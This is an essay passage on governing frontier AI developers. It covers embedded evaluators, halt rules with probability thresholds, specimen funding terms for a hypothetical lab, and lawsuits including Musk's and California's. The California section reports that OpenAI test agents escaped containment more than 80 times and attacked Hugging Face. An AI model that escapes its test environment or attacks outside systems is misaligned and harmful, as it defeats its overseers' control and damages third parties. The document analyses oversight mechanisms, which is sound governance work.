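The closest thing developers have offered to this combination is embedded evaluators, like the Apollo team at OpenAI. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's, partly so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business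 with the developers they assess.

Amodei had named METR as a possible evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. A contract can prevent revocation by guaranteeing access for several years. METR's size and its ties to Anthropic's staff are harder to fix, because few people have the skills to do evaluations and most of them know each other.

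A right to information also makes people more careful about what they write down. If a frank memo can cost the company a $25 million payment, managers will have the discussion in person instead. This affects automatic logs less than minutes, so an overseer should ask for logs first.

Employees also need to know what they may share. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI said the three researchers it dismissed in October had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. A written list of permitted disclosures might have prevented that dispute.

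### Testing the overseer

A year without a disaster says little about whether an overseer is effective, just as it says little about whether a model is safe. The number of times an overseer halts a model isn't a much better measure. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative, since managers may fix a problem before anyone has to stop them. They also warn against judging people by results alone, which can lead a surgeon to refuse the sickest patients to protect his record. An overseer judged by the absence of accidents could likewise refuse every model.

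A drill would be more direct. An outside examiner could give the overseer files on 20 invented models, ten of them with planted faults, and see which ones she stops. This would give only very rough estimates of d and f. If she catches eight of the ten faults, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. A yearly drill can therefore expose an overseer who doesn't read the files, but it can't distinguish a good one from an average one.

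Whoever grades the overseer gains power over her, and she may start preparing for the drills instead of looking for new dangers. The examiner then needs oversight too, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that there is "no last checker, only the next one." A sensible limit is that a poor grade can lead to the overseer's removal but can never cancel a halt she has already ordered.

### Rules for halting work

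Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor inside each laboratory with the power to stop any action on a short, published list. Their examples are starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability level, and letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

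The paper lists the rules that a power to order a stop needs, but does not set most of the numbers. The rules have to settle what evidence justifies a stop and how long it lasts. The supervisor could order a short emergency stop, but only the independent body could extend it. The laboratory would have the right to a fast appeal. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in the idea.

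The numerical example suggests how much evidence to require. Let p be the chance that a particular model is dangerous. Releasing it is worth 100 − pH on average and holding it back is worth 40, so a permanent halt makes sense when

p > 60/H.

The threshold is 30% for a harm of 200 and 6% for a harm of 1,000. A rule that the danger must be more likely than not, the usual standard in civil lawsuits, would let through many models that the overseer ought to stop.

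A short pause needs even less evidence. Suppose a two-week pause costs 2 and shows for certain whether the model is dangerous. It is worth ordering when p > 2/(H − 60), which is about 0.2% for a harm of 1,000. Real investigations often end without a clear answer, so the true threshold is higher, but there is still a good case for a stricter standard of evidence after the first two weeks. The agreement also has to stop an overseer from ordering repeated emergency halts on the same evidence.

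Appeals can undo the benefit if the developer may release the model while waiting for a ruling. A halt should stay in force during the appeal, and the referee should have a short deadline.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the laboratory to publish every override of a stop, with the reason and the name of the person responsible. But a stop that managers can override is only a warning, and a developer facing a large loss may accept the embarrassment of publishing an override. An overseer with enough leverage should insist that only an outside panel can lift a stop.

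The supervisor would also have to record her decisions not to act, and someone else would review them. The paper's example is FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

A halt at one laboratory may only help its rivals. The authors therefore propose that the power to stop training and releases take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed. A single donor can't usually arrange that, so it will have to offer enough money to compensate the laboratory for delays or settle for a shorter list of demands.

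### Specimen terms

In a hypothetical example, the Larkfield Fund is giving $200 million to Tern, a young laboratory for which that is a lot of money. The Fund chooses an outside Evaluator and a three-person Committee with its own technical staff. The Fund and Tern each pick one member of a referee Panel, and those two members pick the third.

| Subject | Term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The Fund pays in eight half-yearly installments of $25 million. Each is due only if the Evaluator certifies that Tern has kept these terms. | The Fund keeps something to withhold for four years. |
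| Minimum | No model leaves the Secure Environment until it passes a named test that the Evaluator runs. | Nobody has to win a vote to stop a model that fails. |
| Discretion | The Committee may halt training, internal use or release, even if the model has passed. | Tern may learn to game the test. |
| Transfer of control | If Tern skips a test or takes more than three days to report an escape, the Committee appoints its head of security until the Panel finds that Tern has fixed the problem. | Missed deadlines are easy to prove, and a trigger based on capabilities would give Tern a reason not to look for them. |
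| Information | Tern sends original test logs and incident reports to an outside server. The Committee may show them to the Evaluator and the Panel. | Committee members can prove what they know. |
| Emergency halt | Two Committee members may halt work for 14 days by giving written reasons to suspect serious danger. A second emergency halt needs new evidence. | A short pause is cheap, but repeated ones are not. |
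| Longer halt | The Panel may extend a halt by up to 90 days at a time if it finds at least a 5% chance of serious harm. | Waiting until harm is more likely than not would be reckless. |
| Appeal | Tern may appeal at once. The Panel rules within 10 days, and the halt continues until it does. | Tern gets mistakes corrected quickly but can't release the model first. |
| Publication | Within 30 days, the Committee publishes every halt, every reversal and every decision not to act on a staff warning, naming who decided and why. It may leave out details that would help an attacker. | Outsiders can spot both excessive caution and neglect. |
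| The Committee's own performance | An outside examiner runs a yearly drill with 20 cases. The Panel may replace a member for repeated failures, lateness or a conflict of interest, but not because a halt was expensive. | Members have a reason to stay alert and no reason to approve a release just to keep their seats. |
| Waivers | The Fund and Tern may waive a term only if a trustee with no stake in either of them agrees. | The people a model could hurt take no part in the negotiations. |
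| Duration | The terms last ten years and survive new funding, a sale of the company and a stock market listing. | Tern may become more dangerous as it succeeds. |

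## Enforcing the terms

Suppose Tern releases a model that the Committee has halted. The Larkfield Fund can stop paying at once, and because it signed the agreement, it can also sue. But it would probably get little in damages. A court normally awards the money the winning side lost through the breach, and the Fund has lost none, because the danger is to other people. The Fund therefore needs a court order requiring Tern to withdraw the model. The Committee's members did not sign the agreement, so they may have to wait for the Fund to act unless the agreement gives them their own right to sue.

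### Who can go to court

| Who | Can sue over | Can get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party to a contract | Any broken term | An order to comply, or damages | It may have lost no money |
| A director | Refused access to the company's records | An order to open them | Someone must have kept the records |
| Stockholders of a public benefit corporation | Directors' failure to balance profit with the public benefit | An order, or money paid to the company | An ownership threshold and lenient review |
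| A donor to a charity | Terms that the donor reserved a right to enforce | An order, or sometimes the gift back | Usually no right to sue without such a term |
| A state attorney general | Misuse of a charity, and breaches of general law | Orders, penalties and sometimes new directors | Few staff and many other duties |
| Someone the developer has injured | That person's own loss | Mainly damages | The harm has already happened |

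If managers refuse to give information to a director of a Delaware company, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, which can rule quickly. The company then has to prove that the director wants the records for an improper purpose. This wouldn't directly help Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's SSC, because he is not a director of the company. He would have to rely on the nonprofit's contracts with the company or the nonprofit's rights as a stockholder. An overseer should therefore write into its agreement that everyone on its committee has a director's right to information, with the same burden of proof on the company.

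Stockholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue over the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2% of its shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. OpenAI is unlisted, and 2% of it would be worth about $28 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking. Going public made Anthropic's directors far easier to sue, because the $2 million threshold equals only about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83.

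Directors meet the balancing duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Careful directors will rarely fail that test, so a suit against them is hard to win. And a stockholder who loses money when a release is delayed may well sue the directors for being too cautious.

A donor usually can't sue a charity over how it uses a gift, so a donor who wants that right should reserve it in the gift agreement. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita notes that typically only state attorneys general can enforce nonprofit directors' duties, and that their offices are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. Anthropic isn't a charity, so it lacks even this supervision. Anthropic said in 2023 that the company itself and groups of large, long-term stockholders can enforce its trust agreement.

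### Why the public usually cannot sue

Under Delaware law, a public benefit corporation's directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Charity law similarly gives enforcement to one official instead of the beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and if each of them could sue, the courts would face constant lawsuits from people who disagreed about what the mission required. Contract law lets outsiders enforce an agreement only if the parties intended to give them that right.

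Everyone else can petition the attorney general. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked California's attorney general to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 groups, asked him to revisit his agreement with the company, but neither it nor the foundation could force him to act.

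Four nonprofits took a different approach on November 12, 2026, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law, seeking a halt to new models. A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property. According to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*, the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms from the companies' models. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a case doctors brought against the insurer Aetna. The argument may get the nonprofits a hearing, but they would still have to justify an order halting new models at all five companies.

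A private agreement can avoid this difficulty by naming two or three watchdog groups that can enforce it. To reassure the developer, the parties could allow those groups to seek orders but not money, and only after the outside evaluator has found a breach. Tallarita wants outsiders to have both the power and strong incentives to enforce a company's mission, though he admits that designing such incentives may be impossible.

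### What a court can order

Damages arrive after the harm, and a court can't easily put a price on an increased risk of catastrophe. It could make the developer give up its profits instead, but that alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose a forbidden release earns $500 million a month and a court takes four months to stop it. The developer has made $2 billion. If it had a 70% chance of losing the case and could lose only those profits, it still gained 0.3 × $2 billion = $600 million on average. To make the breach unprofitable, a further penalty P would have to satisfy

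0.7 × P > 0.3 × $2 billion,

so P would have to be more than about $860 million. Courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that goes well beyond a reasonable estimate of the loss. Unpaid installments are safer, because the agreement can provide that the overseer never owes them to a developer in breach.

An injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, suits safety terms better. A judge can grant a temporary one within days if the overseer is likely to win and waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. But the duty must be clear enough to write into an order. A judge can order a developer to keep a model in the Secure Environment until it passes version 3 of the Test, but would have little to enforce if the contract required only "appropriate corrective action". Timing also matters, because a developer can switch off a model it runs on its own servers but can't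 recall one whose weights people have downloaded.

A control right often works without going to court, as the SSC's two formal delays apparently did. If a developer resists, the enforcement procedure depends on the type of right. Delaware has a fast procedure for deciding who a company's rightful directors are, which would help the OpenAI Foundation if managers refused to recognize its appointees. The SSC's approval right is in a contract between the Foundation and the company, so enforcing it would take an ordinary lawsuit, though a court could speed it up. A court can also treat an act that violates a company's charter as invalid, whereas an act that only breaks a contract usually stands unless a judge orders otherwise, so an overseer should try to get its most important veto into the charter.

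Courts can't give a board real authority. A judge couldn't have helped OpenAI's directors in November 2023, because nobody disputed their legal right to dismiss Altman.

### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Musk sued as a donor, and his case reached a three-week trial in Oakland. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves at his expense, and Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. He also wanted the court to undo the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

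On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment. Because he filed in August 2024, he couldn't rely on harm from before August 2021 for the first claim or August 2022 for the second. The cutoff for his later claim against Microsoft was November 2021, as International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports. Musk argued that he understood the extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known much sooner because he was so close to its early workings.

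Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI had an appeal there by July, but in a separate trade secrets case.

The verdict shows that delay can defeat a founding promise, but not that such promises are unenforceable, because the jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken one. OpenAI changed gradually, with a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and larger deals afterward, and a donor who waits to see how a change turns out may run out of time. The period for suing often starts when the claimant learns of a breach or should have, so an overseer who learns more from a seat on the board has to act sooner than an outsider. Delaware law offers a remedy by letting the parties to a written contract involving at least $100,000 agree to allow up to 20 years for lawsuits.

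The promise Musk sued over was also hard to enforce. Tallarita, writing soon after Musk first sued, doubted that the "founding agreement" was a real contract. Its commitment to develop AGI for the public benefit "when applicable" let the board decide when it applied. Tallarita thinks a donor could do better with a detailed contract that prohibited particular transactions, such as licensing technology to for-profit firms. But he doubts that any contract could specify whom to hire as chief executive, and he expects serious AI companies to reject one that restricted them too much.

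Even a timely suit might have produced the wrong remedy for safety. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with OpenAI's for-profit entity, which had created something like $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about stolen charitable money, but a charity can grow very rich while the company it controls becomes more dangerous. An overseer therefore shouldn't leave a court to measure a safety breach by the charity's wealth.

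California's attorney general could have avoided the doubts about a donor's right to sue by joining Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but he chose not to. According to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, his office stayed involved as the state's overseer of nonprofits. It used that position to negotiate the 2025 memorandum.

### California's suit over escaped agents

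About seven weeks before his office signed the memorandum, Attorney General Rob Bonta described his approach to ChatGPT's safety in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). He was willing to let OpenAI choose its methods and said his office was "interested in the outcome." The memorandum, however, dealt mostly with control. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Bonta opened an investigation, and on November 16 he sued in San Francisco Superior Court.

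The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* has two legal grounds. The first is the unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a considerable number of people. For this claim, California doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a promise. It argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

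California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. By the state's account, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, but an investigator can't judge how serious the incidents were from a count alone.

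OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

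The state wants an injunction, repayment of money obtained unfairly, surrender of profits, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against both the company and the Foundation, the penalties could reach $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had seen a misleading statement, they could reach $5 billion. The injunction probably matters more for safety than penalties of either size.

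Neither ground is a breach of the memorandum. California could still cite the memorandum as evidence, but the state can win without a judge interpreting any of the memorandum's clauses, so a win would show little about how enforceable those clauses are.

The state has practical reasons to prefer general law here. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes no promise to contain test agents and no penalty for a breach. Its closest term on disclosure requires "timely information" about OpenAI's operations in connection with regular meetings, and lawyers could argue for a long time over what that requires. Its parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so the company could argue that the state has to enforce it through the nonprofit. The lawsuit names both the company and the nonprofit directly. The memorandum also preserves each side's rights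 in other litigation, so Bonta gave up nothing by signing it.

A private overseer such as a donor can't rely on general law as easily as a state can, because it can't issue a subpoena before suing or claim civil penalties on the state's behalf. The agreement has to give it rights to logs, interviews and quick court orders. The deception claim also makes a developer's public assurances legally risky, so careful lawyers may advise the company to promise less. An overseer should get those promises into a contract before that happens.

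A court might also create a control right under general law. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, has asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November. If the judge grants it, someone will have to decide who the overseer is and what it can stop, just as the parties to a negotiated agreement must.

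### How long the terms last

The memorandum ends only if both parties consent in writing, but they could also agree to loosen it, and the text doesn't require them to consult anyone else or tell the public. A private agreement can require public notice of any amendment, in addition to the independent trustee's consent that the Larkfield terms require.

OpenAI can also weaken some terms without ending the memorandum. The Foundation would lose its appointment power and vetoes if its board gave up its Class N stock. The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of a change of control and could use that time to prepare a lawsuit, but the memorandum gives him no veto.

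Bonta signed on behalf of the People of California, so the memorandum should outlast his time in office, but his successors will decide whether to enforce it and may have other priorities. The state also depends on the industry. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a future attorney general might hesitate. Delaware's separate commitments provide some protection if California stops enforcing the memorandum.

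A stock market listing wouldn't end the memorandum either, and it isn't among the changes that require 21 days' notice. A listing would lower the stake needed to bring a stockholder suit from 2% of OpenAI to $2 million in shares. It would also make false statements about safety riskier for the company, because investors could sue over them. But many of those investors would want faster releases, so EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to check OpenAI's compliance before any listing.

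He has some basis for reopening the deal, because he reserved all his rights and his decision not to object depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete. If OpenAI misled him in 2025, he could argue that the condition was never met. But a court would be reluctant to unwind a restructuring after investors had paid billions in reliance on it, and much more reluctant after the public had bought shares. A private overseer should specify a smaller remedy for false information, such as an immediate outside audit at the developer's expense and a halt to new releases until the audit is finished.
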